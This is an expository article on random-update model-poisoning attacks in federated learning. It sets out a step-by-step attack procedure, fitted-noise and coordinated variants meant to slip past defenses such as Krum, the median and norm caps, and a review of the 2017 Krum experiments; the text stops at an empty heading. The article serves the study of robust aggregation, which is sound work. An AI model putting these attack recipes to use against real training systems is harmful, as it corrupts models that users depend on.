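# Random malicious device attacks as a baseline for model poisoning in federated learning

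## How federated learning works and what a random attack is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. Each device, such as a phone, hospital computer or sensor, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which merges them into the next version of the model. Google introduced the method in 2017. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's voice assistant Siri and a risk-prediction service at WeBank among its uses.

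Anyone who controls a participating device can send the server whatever numbers they like. In a random malicious device attack (or random attack), the device sends random numbers instead of the results of training. This is about the simplest attack possible, so researchers use it as a baseline. They run it under the same conditions as a more carefully designed attack and compare the damage. How informative the comparison is depends on what the random devices send, which varies between papers more than a reader would expect from their shared terms.

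### One training round

A model's parameters are a long list of numbers that training adjusts to reduce the model's errors. In each round of federated training, the server sends the current parameters, wₜ, to the devices it has selected. Each device k trains the model on its own nₖ data samples, usually for several passes, and uploads its update, uₖ, which is the difference between its new parameters and wₜ. The server then combines the updates of all m devices into the next shared model using a fixed formula called the aggregation rule. Rounds repeat until the model is accurate enough or a preset number of rounds is complete.

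The plain aggregation rule is averaging, with each device weighted by the size of its data:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₘuₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

If a device with 100 samples sends an update that would raise a parameter by 0.3, and a device with 200 samples sends one that would lower it by 0.3, the parameter falls by 0.1. The server usually relies on each device to report its own sample count nₖ, so a malicious device can overstate its weight as well as falsify its update.

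Systems differ in what the devices upload. In some, devices send complete new parameters, wₜ + uₖ, instead of only the changes uₖ. The weighted mean of these parameters is the same model the server would get by adding the weighted mean of the changes to wₜ, because the weights add up to one. In others, devices send gradients (a gradient points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest), and the server multiplies the combined gradient by a small step size and subtracts it from wₜ. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) uses gradients. The choice makes little difference when all devices are honest, but it matters when some send random numbers, because the same numbers affect the model differently depending on whether the server treats them as a change, a gradient or a complete set of parameters.

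### Why bad updates get in

To verify an update, the server would have to repeat the training on the device's data, which federated learning is designed to keep hidden from it. Li and colleagues call these datasets "private, uninspectable". The server can still compare updates with one another and treat outliers with suspicion. This works best when all devices hold similar data, but in practice the data are often non-IID, meaning that they differ systematically from device to device. For example, a phone whose owner types in Portuguese will send an unusual but legitimate update to a keyboard model trained mostly on English.

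A malicious device may be a real one that an attacker has hijacked or a fake one that the attacker has registered. Fake devices are easy to register where participants can join and leave freely. Even when a device's owner is honest, someone else may carry out an attack. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021) points out that an outsider who controls any part of a client's data pipeline can attack through that client, and Li and colleagues add that a "middleman" can replace an update on its way to the server.

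*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates the cost of making 5% of the participants malicious in a system of about 3,400 devices. Hijacking 170 real devices would cost $17,000, or $100 each, while adding 179 fake ones would cost $179. The hijacked devices did more harm. When the server capped the size of updates, they lowered accuracy by 3.03 percentage points, compared with 1.44 for the fake ones. But hijacking a device gives the attacker a real user's data, and a random attack in its simplest form uses no data, so a random attacker has little reason to pay for hijacking.

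The expected share of malicious devices is less settled. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) assumes it is small because nobody is likely to control more than a few percent of billions of devices. That argument is persuasive for hijacked phones but much less so for fake accounts, which cost a dollar each.

### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting a model during its training. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, for example by swapping the labels of images, and the device then trains normally and produces a harmful update. In model poisoning, which includes random attacks, the attacker writes the update directly instead of producing it through training.

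Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the shared model's accuracy in general. In a targeted attack the attacker wants particular mistakes and otherwise leaves the model working; a backdoor, for instance, might make an image classifier fail only on cars of an unusual colour. Random numbers carry no information about any particular mistake, so the random attack is untargeted. (Usage is not uniform here. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reserves "model poisoning" for attacks that make the model misread certain inputs, and uses "Byzantine" for those that stop it from converging.)

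"Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it describes a machine that may behave in any way. The term covers malice and also accidents, such as the stalled processes and biased data samples that Blanchard and colleagues mention. A device that sends random numbers can therefore represent either a broken participant or a hostile one.

### Rules that limit the harm

Averaging offers no protection, because every update enters the sum in full. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear combination of updates, including averaging, tolerates even one Byzantine device, because an attacker who knows the other updates can make the result any vector they choose. A random attacker does not choose the result, but averaging is vulnerable to random updates too. Researchers have proposed many robust aggregation rules to address this weakness, and three of them recur throughout the literature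 on random attacks.

To compute the median, the server sorts the values from all devices for each parameter separately and takes the middle one. As long as malicious devices are in the minority, the median lies between two honest values, however extreme the malicious ones are.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server discards the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest. If b is at least the number of malicious devices, any malicious value that remains lies within the range of the honest ones. The server has to choose b in advance, without knowing how many malicious devices there are.

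Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most f of the n devices are malicious. It scores each update by adding up the n − f − 2 smallest squared distances to the other updates, then uses the update with the lowest score as the result and discards the rest. The score must include only the nearest updates. If it counted every distance, colluding devices could send distant vectors to pull the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and another colluder could get its update selected by placing it at the new centre.

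To see how the rules work on a single parameter, suppose four honest devices with equal amounts of data send changes of 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.0, and one malicious device sends −8.0.

| Rule | Calculation | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (0.6 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3 − 8.0) / 5 | −0.8 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | (0.6 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 | 0.9 |
| Median | middle value of −8.0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.0 |
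| Krum, f = 1 | update with the lowest score | 1.1 |

With five devices and f = 1, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The value 1.1 has squared distances of 0.01 to 1.0 and 0.04 to 1.3, so its score is 0.05, the lowest of the five. The value −8.0 has a score of about 155. Averaging moves the parameter in the wrong direction, while the robust rules all stay close to the average of the honest updates.

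These defenses also discard honest updates. In the example, the trimmed mean discards the honest 1.3 along with the −8.0, and Krum discards three of the four honest updates. When the data are non-IID, the discarded updates may contain information that the model can't learn from any other device. Krum's guarantee also requires that n exceed 2f + 2, that the honest gradients vary little relative to the length of the true gradient, and that the honest devices all sample their data from the same distribution. Non-IID data violate the last condition.

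### The random attack as a procedure

Written out as steps, the basic attack is short:

1. The malicious device joins the training and receives the shared model like any other participant. From the model the attacker reads off the number of parameters, d.
2. The attacker picks a probability distribution and a scale, usually once and for the whole training run.
3. In each round the device skips training and draws d random numbers independently, one for each parameter.
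4. The device uploads the d numbers in the format of an honest update, together with a claimed data size where the server asks for one.

The device repeats the last two steps with new numbers each time the server selects it for a round. An attacker with several devices can have each one draw its own numbers, which partly cancel in the average, or have them all send the same vector.

The scale deserves the most attention of these settings, because a "random attack" with no stated scale could be anything from a nuisance to an attack that wrecks the model. The −8.0 in the example above would be extremely unlikely from a Gaussian (the bell-shaped normal distribution) centred on zero with a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. With a spread of 10, more than two draws in five land at least that far from zero. If the device had drawn −0.2 instead, plain averaging would have moved the parameter by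 0.76, close to the honest devices' own updates.

A random attack requires very little knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues assume attackers who know the aggregation rule and every honest update and can collude, but a random attacker needs none of these advantages. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) describes a "randomized attack", in which the device returns random model parameters, as degrading the model rapidly but being relatively easy to detect, because the malicious responses stand out from the trustworthy ones. This is true of large random values, but less so of values drawn from a distribution that the attacker has matched to the honest updates.

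### Variants

The main variants differ in the distribution, in what the server takes the numbers to be, and in what the attacker has to know.

| Variant | What the device sends for each parameter | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean | A draw from a Gaussian centred on zero, with a chosen spread | The number of parameters |
| Uniform | A draw from a fixed range in which every value is equally likely | The number of parameters |
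| Random weights | A random value in place of the parameter itself | The number of parameters |
| Fitted | A draw from a Gaussian with the mean and spread of the honest updates | Honest updates, or a good estimate of them |
| Added noise | A trained or received value plus a Gaussian draw | The received model, and local data if the device trains first |

The zero-mean variant is the simplest to analyse because the device is as likely to push a parameter up as down. The uniform variant behaves much the same at a comparable scale. Hasan (2023), in *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning*, illustrates it with 15 clients training an image classifier, where the malicious ones upload either the opposite of the true values or random numbers between −1 and 1 in every round. Numbers drawn uniformly from that range have a standard deviation of about 0.58, so a zero-mean Gaussian with the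 same standard deviation produces vectors of about the same length. Hasan discusses the case under data poisoning, although the clients falsify parameters rather than their data.

Random weights are easy to confuse with a random update, but they affect the model differently. If the server expects complete parameters and a device sends a random vector r, the device effectively proposes the change r − wₜ. For a parameter that is currently 0.4 and a random draw of 0.1, a device that sends the draw as an update proposes raising the parameter to 0.5, while one that sends it as a weight proposes lowering the parameter to 0.1. When the draws centre on zero, random weights therefore pull every parameter towards zero on average, erasing part of what the model has learned, whereas a random update only adds noise.

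Some participants submit random weights to free-ride: they want the finished model, or a reward for helping to train it, without doing the work. Li and colleagues describe a "Random Weights Attack" in which a participant samples each value uniformly from a preset range and submits the result to pass as a contributor. Harm to the model is a side effect, but the server receives the same sort of numbers as it would from a malicious device.

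The fitted variant requires the attacker to know what honest devices send. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean and spread of the honest values and draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and spread. Each value in the resulting update is plausible, and on average the update matches the honest devices' average update. However, it doesn't preserve the relationships between parameters, because the device draws each one separately.

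An attacker can get the estimates in several ways. One who has hijacked a number of devices can let them train honestly and measure the results. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* describes an easier method. Late in training, the updates change little from one round to the next, so a participant can subtract its own contribution from the last shared model and get a fair estimate of everyone else's combined contribution. This gives the attacker the mean but not the spread, which requires individual updates.

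An attack can use these statistics and still be unsophisticated. "Little is Enough", one of the best-known crafted attacks, also starts from the mean and spread of updates, but its attacker chooses the deviation from the mean deliberately, while the fitted variant draws it at random for each parameter. Comparing the two under the same conditions isolates the value of the deliberate choice, which a comparison with wide zero-mean noise cannot do.

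Adding noise to a model is a borderline case of a random attack. In *CyberForce* (2023), a system in which devices jointly learn how to respond to malware, the malicious participants train as usual and then inject "50% Gaussian noise" into the neural network after each round, so what they send still contains part of the honest training. If a device instead adds zero-mean noise to the shared model it has just received and returns the sum as its new parameters, the server subtracts the old model and is left with only the noise, which is equivalent to a zero-mean random update.

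### Names in the literature

The phrase "random malicious device" is rare, and most papers write "random attack", "Gaussian attack", "random weights" or "random model poisoning" instead. Kai Li and co-authors, who design crafted attacks on federated learning, compare them with Gaussian noise but give this baseline a different name in each paper. *User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "DP-based attack", after differential privacy, a technique that protects personal data by adding noise. The malicious devices add the noise to their own updates and adjust its variance over time to do more damage, which makes this a stronger baseline than noise of a fixed size. *Biasing Federated Learning with A New Adversarial Graph Attention Network* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an "additive noise-based biasing attack", in which the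 device adds noise to the shared model it receives and can enlarge the noise with a scaling factor. *Explainable Graph Attention-Driven Fairness Manipulation for Federated Learning in EdgeIoT* (Li, Zheng and colleagues) uses nearly the same attack as its baseline and calls it a "noise poisoning attack".

Papers may use different names for the same attack, or the same name for different attacks. The life-cycle survey by Li and colleagues defines the random attack in its text as replacing the original gradient with random values, but in its table of formulas the attacker multiplies the gradient by a random matrix. If the multiplication is entry by entry, values near zero stay near zero and the update keeps a trace of the honest one, whereas replacement leaves none.

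## What random updates do to the shared model

Under plain averaging, a few lines of algebra give the effect of a random attack. Suppose n devices with equal amounts of data take part in a round, m of them are malicious, and the model has d parameters. Call the average of the n − m honest updates the honest step, h. Each malicious device sends a vector r of d independent draws from a Gaussian centred on zero with spread s. The server adds up all the updates and divides by n, so the shared model moves by

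(n − m)/n · h + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/n

The first term is the honest step, which shrinks because the malicious devices count towards n without contributing any training. If 10 of 100 devices are malicious, the honest step is a tenth shorter. This slows training a little but doesn't change its direction.

The second term is noise. For any one parameter the m draws partly cancel, since some are positive and some negative. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum has variance ms², and dividing by n leaves a spread of s√m/n. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the noise has a length of about

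s√(md)/n

This figure is nearly exact for a model of realistic size. Vaswani shows in *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML* that the length of a vector of d independent draws with standard deviation 1 stays close to √d, and that the likely deviation from √d doesn't grow with d.

If the malicious devices all send the same vector of length s√d, their updates don't cancel, and they add a vector of length (m/n)s√d to the average. This is √m times the length that independent draws of the same size would add. A hundred coordinated devices therefore shift the average as far as 10,000 uncoordinated ones would in a system of the same size.

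### A worked example

In this example, 10 of 100 devices are malicious, the model has 10,000 parameters, and the honest step has length 1, which shrinks to 0.9. The last column of the table gives the cosine between the honest step and the step the model takes under independent noise. A cosine of 1 means the two steps point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Spread s | Length of one random update | Independent noise in the average | Aligned updates in the average | Cosine with the honest step |
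|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 632 | 2,000 | 0.001 |

At a spread of 0.01, the attack is hardly noticeable. The noise becomes larger than the honest contribution at a spread of about 0.28. At 200, the value Blanchard and colleagues used in 2017, the noise typically moves each parameter by about 6 per round, while the honest step moves it by about 0.01, so training fails. If the server treats the submitted numbers as gradients, its step size scales the honest and random parts equally, so their ratio stays the same.

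The same spread can have a negligible effect in one system and ruin the model in another. If the model had a million parameters and the honest step still had length 1, a spread of 0.01 would produce noise of 0.32 instead of 0.03. If a paper states the spread but not the size of the honest updates, readers can't tell how strong its random attack is.

Adding devices reduces independent noise. With 10,000 devices and the same 10% malicious share, the noise at a spread of 0.01 falls from 0.03 to 0.003, while aligned updates still add 0.1. But the honest step may shrink too. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) trained a next-word model on Stack Overflow posts and found that quadrupling the number of devices per round halved the length of the averaged update. The individual updates were almost perpendicular, so they cancelled much as random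 vectors do. Where that holds, a bigger system is no better protected against independent noise, because the noise and the honest step shrink together. It is worse protected against aligned updates, because they don't shrink.

This also affects whether a random update is small compared with an honest one. If 90 honest updates are nearly perpendicular and average to a step of length 1, each has a length of about 9.5. A random update with a spread of 0.01 is then about a tenth as long. Ten malicious devices that matched the honest length would add noise of 0.30, or 0.95 if they aligned their updates, which is slightly more than the 0.9 from all the honest devices.

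### Noise that averages to zero, and noise that doesn't

Zero-mean noise leaves the expected direction of training unchanged. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, state a theorem to this effect for linear regression when malicious devices add noise to their trained updates. The expected shift in the parameters is proportional to the malicious devices' share of the total weight, and otherwise depends on the mean of the noise and how the noise interacts with the data. Both contributions are zero when the noise has zero mean and the attacker draws it independently of the data.

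But the theorem concerns the average value of the parameters, and a model can get worse without that average moving. Suppose the error depends on a single parameter w as (w − 1)², so the best value is w = 1. Disturbances of +0.2 and −0.2 from that value average to zero, but each raises the error by 0.04. Near a good solution, the added error grows with the square of the noise, so noise with ten times the spread adds about a hundred times as much error.

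Some experiments use noise with a nonzero mean, which doesn't cancel when the server averages the updates. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), the malicious devices add Gaussian noise with a mean and variance of 0.1 to their updates. With 10,000 parameters, the mean is a vector of length 10 that every malicious device shares, while the random part on each device has a length of about 32. If 10 of 100 devices are malicious, each part adds a vector of length about 1 to the average. The mean therefore acts as a coordinated push about as large as the random part, in the same direction every round.

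Malicious devices that send random weights also pull the parameters in a shared direction, towards zero. The server's new model is (n − m)/n · (wₜ + h) plus the usual noise. If 10% of the devices are malicious, the parameters shrink by a tenth in each round before the honest devices correct anything. If the current parameter vector has a length of 20, that pull has a length of 2, far more than the noise from draws of modest spread.

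### Accumulation over many rounds

Over T rounds, the variances of fresh, independent noise add up in the same way as they do across devices, so its total length grows as √T. A push in a fixed direction grows as T. An attacker can coordinate across devices, across rounds, or both. For the example with a spread of 0.01, the total displacement after 100 rounds would be:

| | New draws every round | Same draws every round |
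|---|---|---|
| Each device has its own vector | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| All malicious devices share one vector | 1 | 10 |

These figures assume that the same ten malicious devices take part in every round and that the honest devices don't correct for the displacement. The second assumption is unrealistic, since honest devices start each round from the disturbed model and train it back towards lower error. If honest training removes a tenth of the displacement per round, the total from independent noise levels off at about 0.07 and the total from the fully coordinated push at 1. The coordinated total is then about 14 times larger, compared with about 3 times larger in a single round. Where training barely affects the error, honest devices correct little, and the displacement builds up for longer.

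An attacker can choose the fixed direction without knowing anything about the model. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) moved an accurate model step by step along a random direction until it was almost guessing at random. They also measured how the updates in earlier attacks cancel out over the rounds. A random attack is weak over many rounds mainly because the device keeps changing its random direction.

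Defenses can also use the difference between √T and T. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeguardSGD, in which the server adds up each device's gradients over a window of rounds and removes any device whose total strays too far from that of a typical device. The threshold grows roughly as the square root of the window's length, because honest devices' sampling errors accumulate at that rate. A steady push eventually crosses the threshold, while independent zero-mean noise no larger than the honest errors stays below it but does little damage.

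Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a server which ignores past rounds can't fully defend against small coordinated pushes, because each one fits within the normal variation of honest gradients. They propose that each device send a running average of its gradients. Averaging shrinks the errors in honest gradients but not a constant push, which makes the push easier to distinguish from normal variation. This method assumes that honest devices sample from the same data. With non-IID data, an honest device may also push steadily in its own direction, which makes its history look suspicious.

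### Direction, length and distance

A random vector in a large model is almost perpendicular to the honest step. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation s in every parameter has the same distribution in every direction. Its component along the honest step is therefore a single draw of typical size s, while the whole vector has length of about s√d, where d is the number of parameters. The cosine of the angle between the vector and the honest step is the ratio of the two, typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 with 10,000 parameters. (*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives this as the expected cosine, but the expected cosine is zero because positive and negative values are equally likely.) *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that the angle follows a bell curve around 90 degrees whose width shrinks as 1/√d, which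 gives a spread of about 0.6 degrees with 10,000 parameters. A random update is as likely to help training as to oppose it, and its effect either way is very small.

Comparing devices in pairs would do little to help the server catch random updates, because the honest updates that Charles and colleagues measured were almost perpendicular to one another, just as random updates are. Comparing each update with the average of many others works better if the honest devices share even a slight common direction. Suppose the cosine between two honest updates averages 0.01. The cosine between one honest update and the average of 89 others is then about 0.07, while the cosine for a random update is typically about 0.01 in size. An honest device with unusual data could still fail this test.

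Large noise is easy to detect from an update's length. A random update with a spread of 200 is 20,000 long, far longer than any honest update in the example. But an unusually long update isn't necessarily malicious. Charles and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten characters without any malicious devices. As they raised the number of devices per round from 10 to 800, the share of runs in which training accuracy at least halved in a single round rose from 0% to 80%. The averaged update spiked in length each time this happened. Capping the length of every update prevented these failures, and a cap also limits the effect of a random attack. With a cap of 9.5, the noise in the last row of the worked example's table falls from 632 to 0.30.

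Erratic changes over time can also help identify a device that draws new random numbers every round. The MineDetect system in *Detecting Untargeted Attacks and Mitigating Unreliable Updates in Federated Learning* (2025) tracks each participant's values over the last five rounds and looks for unusually high variance, along with unusually large parameters. An attacker who repeats one random vector would avoid the variance check but would be easier to catch by adding up updates over time, as SafeguardSGD does.

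Rules such as Krum compare updates by distance, so the effect of random updates depends on how similar the honest updates are. The squared distance between two perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose a random update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the honest updates. If the honest updates also have length 1 and typically have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, they lie at a squared distance of 0.2 from each other and 2 from the random update, which is therefore an outlier. If the honest updates are instead perpendicular to one another and 9.5 long, they lie at a squared distance of about 180 from each other but only 91 from the random update. The random update is now more central than the honest ones, so Krum would select one of the ten random updates and discard everything the honest devices learned in that round. This doesn't contradict Krum's guarantee, which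 requires honest gradients to vary little relative to the true gradient, but it shows that small noise can do more harm under a robust rule than under averaging.

The median limits large noise differently, because making an extreme value more extreme does not move it. If all ten malicious values for a parameter lie far above the honest ones, the median moves up by five places among the 90 honest values. Independent zero-mean draws fall on both sides, with a typical imbalance of √10, or about three, so the median moves by only one or two places. With m malicious devices, coordination therefore still moves the median about √m times as far.

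### The fitted variant

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) fits Gaussians to the values that all devices, including the compromised ones, would have sent without an attack. Each malicious device then draws its own numbers from these Gaussians.

If the estimates are accurate, the expected value of every malicious update is the honest mean. The expected average is therefore

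((n − m) · h + m · h)/n = h

so the honest step doesn't even shrink. The malicious updates also have the right spread. Write V² for the sum of the honest variances over all parameters. On average, an honest update lies at a squared distance of V² from the mean, and so does a fitted one. Two honest updates lie at a squared distance of about 2V² from each other, as do an honest and a fitted one. By distance, then, the fitted update is no outlier, although distances in some later experiments with language models seem to conflict with this calculation.

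The attack still adds noise of length V√m/n. With the nearly perpendicular honest updates of the example, V is about 9.4 and the noise about 0.30. Even without an attack, the average of N honest updates misses the average over all possible devices by a squared distance of about V²/N. If the attacker fits the Gaussian to the other 90 devices' updates, the squared error is V²(1/90 + 10/100²), or about V²/83, so the average of all 100 updates is about as accurate as an average of 83 honest ones. Ten of the 17 lost updates are missing because the malicious devices don't train, and the noise accounts for the other seven. If the attacker fits to all 100 devices, as Fang and colleagues do, the equivalent is 84.

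An attacker who can observe only the ten devices it has hijacked does even less damage. The mean of the Gaussian is those devices' average update, so the server still receives most of what they learned, and the system performs like one with 91 honest devices. These losses should be hard to see in a model's accuracy, since Charles and colleagues found that adding devices beyond a threshold of between 10 and 50 per round usually brought little or no improvement.

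The real effect could differ from this calculation if the estimated mean or spread is wrong. An error in the mean affects every device that uses the same estimate, so it acts like an aligned update. If the estimate is off by a vector of length 1, ten malicious devices shift the average by 0.1, and if the error persists from round to round, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Overestimating the spread does less harm because the extra noise still cancels.

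Matching each parameter separately also loses the correlations between parameters. Suppose half the honest devices send (1, 1) for two parameters and the other half send (−1, −1). Both parameters have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, but independent draws have opposite signs half the time, which no honest device sends. Li, Cheng and colleagues built a detector that could in principle detect the missing correlations. It compresses a sample of each update's parameters to a few numbers and reconstructs the sample from them, with larger errors for updates that lack the usual structure. They tested it on added noise, reversed updates and backdoors, but not on fitted updates. The detector discards every update whose error exceeds the round's average, so it will usually reject some honest devices even when nobody attacks.

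Non-IID data affect the calculation most. When updates from honest devices vary more, the attacker copies a larger spread, so the attack adds more noise without becoming easier to detect. The count of 83 equivalent devices also depends on devices being interchangeable. If the ten compromised phones were the only ones whose owners typed in Portuguese, replacing their updates with random ones fitted to everyone else's would remove the model's only source of Portuguese, yet the average accuracy across all users might hardly change.

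## Random vectors against averaging and Krum, 2017

The Gaussian attack first appeared in the literature as a test in the paper that introduced Krum. Peva Blanchard, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Julien Stainer, of the Swiss technical university EPFL, posted the theory in March 2017. *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the fuller version they presented that December at the machine-learning conference NIPS, included experiments in which a third of the machines sent random vectors.

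The researchers had data centres in mind rather than phones. Each of n machines, called workers, estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of a shared dataset. Up to f of the workers are Byzantine and may send any vector. If a worker sends nothing, the server treats its vector as zero. A rule that withstands every possible vector also withstands crashes, software bugs and random numbers, so the researchers didn't need to predict what would go wrong.

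### How one worker controls a linear rule

A linear rule multiplies each worker's vector Vᵢ by a fixed nonzero weight λᵢ and adds up the results. Averaging is the case in which every weight is 1/n. Suppose that worker n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector U. Blanchard and colleagues point out that it only has to send

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the honest terms, which cancel and leave U, completing the proof. In the earlier example with five devices, the honest changes add up to 4.0, so the fifth device sends −9.0 to make the average −1.0. Different weights don't help unless the server gives the Byzantine worker a weight of zero, which requires knowing which worker is Byzantine.

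The formula works only because a linear rule does not limit what one worker can contribute. An attacker can exploit the same weakness with large random vectors, without knowing the honest vectors.

### What Krum's guarantee promises

Krum selects the vector that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Its guarantee compares the selected vector, F, with the true gradient, g. For some angle α below 90 degrees, the expected value of F must satisfy

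E[F] · g ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖²

so that on average the model moves in a direction that reduces its error. A second condition limits how often F can be extremely long. Krum meets both conditions whatever the Byzantine workers send, as long as n exceeds 2f + 2, the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution centred on g, and those draws don't scatter too widely. If S is the typical distance between an honest gradient and g, the last requirement is

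η · S < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)]

The guarantee allows Krum to select a Byzantine vector, but limits how far that vector can be from the honest ones. An honest vector's score covers its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and leaves out f + 1 other vectors. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as any neighbour in the score, including Byzantine ones. The distances between honest vectors therefore limit how high an honest vector's score can be. Krum selects a Byzantine vector only if its score is no higher than any honest vector's, so it must lie close to a group of honest vectors.

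The scatter requirement is strict. The table applies the formula to 20 workers. The last column assumes that the gradient from a single example typically differs from g by the length of g, and uses the fact that scatter shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the mini-batch size.

| Byzantine workers, f | η | Largest scatter allowed, as a share of the gradient's length | Examples needed per mini-batch |
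|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 16% | more than 40 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 12% | more than 65 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 7% | more than 208 |
| 8 | 28.4 | 4% | more than 808 |

With six Byzantine workers and a scatter of 3.5%, sin α is about 0.5. Krum's expected vector is then within about 30 degrees of the true gradient, and its component along the gradient is at least about half the gradient's length.

The guarantee weakens as training succeeds, because the gradient shrinks near a good solution while the scatter usually remains. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient tends to zero, but only by assuming that the scatter requirement holds everywhere, including where the gradient has almost vanished. They interpret the result more cautiously, as showing that training reaches an "almost flat" region where the gradient is no longer than η · S and Byzantine workers can use the honest noise to bias Krum's choice.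 A flat region may also be a poor solution, so the theorem does not guarantee an accurate model.

Federated learning can fall far short of these requirements, even apart from non-IID data. In the earlier example with 100 devices, ten of them malicious, the nearly perpendicular honest updates had a scatter of 9.4 around a step of length 1. For those device counts η is about 21, so the scatter would have to be below 0.05, nearly 200 times smaller than it is.

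### The Gaussian test

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) describe the experiments in detail in a patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*. In the main test, 20 workers trained a small neural network with two hidden layers to filter spam, using Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. Each honest worker used mini-batches of three emails. A third of the workers (six or seven) ignored the data and sent random vectors drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 200. A later passage gives 200 as the variance, which would make the standard deviation only about 14, but the description of the experiment specifies the standard deviation.

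The researchers also tested three other rules. Multi-Krum averages the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores, with m set to n − f. Medoid selects the vector with the smallest total distance to all the others. The last rule, 1−p Krum, averages all the vectors with probability p and otherwise applies Krum.

| Rule | No attackers | A third of workers send random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Among the fastest | Never improves |
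| Krum | Among the slowest | About the same as without attackers |
| Multi-Krum | About as fast as averaging | Best of the five, and as good as averaging without attackers |
| Medoid | Among the slowest | About as robust as Krum |
| 1−p Krum | In between | About as robust as Krum |

Averaging fails because the noise is so large. Six random vectors with a spread of 200 add noise with a spread of about 24 to every parameter of the average, or 1.7 if the vectors' spread was really 14.

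Krum withstands the attack because random vectors lie far from the honest ones and from each other. In a model with 10,000 parameters, a random vector would lie about 20,000 from every honest vector and 28,000 from every other random one. With six attackers, Krum scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its 12 nearest vectors, then selects the vector with the lowest score. Each honest vector has 13 other honest vectors near it, so the random ones don't affect its score, while a random vector's score is about 4.8 billion. Krum therefore selects an honest vector in every round, much as it would without an attack. Blanchard and colleagues call the Gaussian behaviour "rather mild".

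The test probably didn't meet the conditions of the guarantee either. With six attackers and mini-batches of three, the scatter requirement holds only if the gradient from a single email typically differs from the true gradient by less than 12% of the true gradient's length. Gradients from single examples usually vary far more than that. Krum passed because the random vectors were so long that it could reject them even without the guarantee.

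### The omniscient test

In a second attack, 45% of the workers were "omniscient". Each computed an accurate gradient from the whole dataset and sent the opposite vector, scaled up to a large length. The researchers ran this test on Spambase and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They also tried a convolutional network, a type designed for images.

Averaging failed again. Krum needed mini-batches of at least 20 examples for its error after 500 rounds to match that of averaging without attackers. If this test also used 20 workers, nine were Byzantine, so 2f + 2 equalled n and Krum succeeded just outside its guarantee, which requires 2f + 2 < n.

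The attackers knew the gradient well but exploited Krum's scoring poorly. Nine attackers who use the same scaling factor send identical vectors, so each has eight neighbours at distance zero. With f = 9, however, the score covers nine neighbours, and the ninth is an honest vector very far away. A tenth attacker would have reduced the score to zero, and Krum would have selected the reversed gradient.

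The referees criticised the experiments more than the theory in their reports, which NIPS (2017) published. One referee noted that the datasets were small enough for a single machine and that the choice of three examples per mini-batch seemed arbitrary. The same referee thought 500 rounds were too few. Krum keeps one worker's vector per round, so even with mini-batches of 100 it would have used only 50,000 examples in 500 rounds, less than one pass through MNIST. The referee also objected that setting m to n − f in Multi-Krum assumes the server knows the number of attackers.

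Another referee voted against the paper, arguing that Krum lagged far behind averaging when there was no attack and became useful only when a third of the workers failed. The first point is fair, though Multi-Krum largely closes that gap. The second is mistaken, because a single worker among 20 would also ruin the model by sending random numbers with a spread of 200, which leaves noise with a spread of 10 in every parameter of the average.

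### Passing the test without a guarantee

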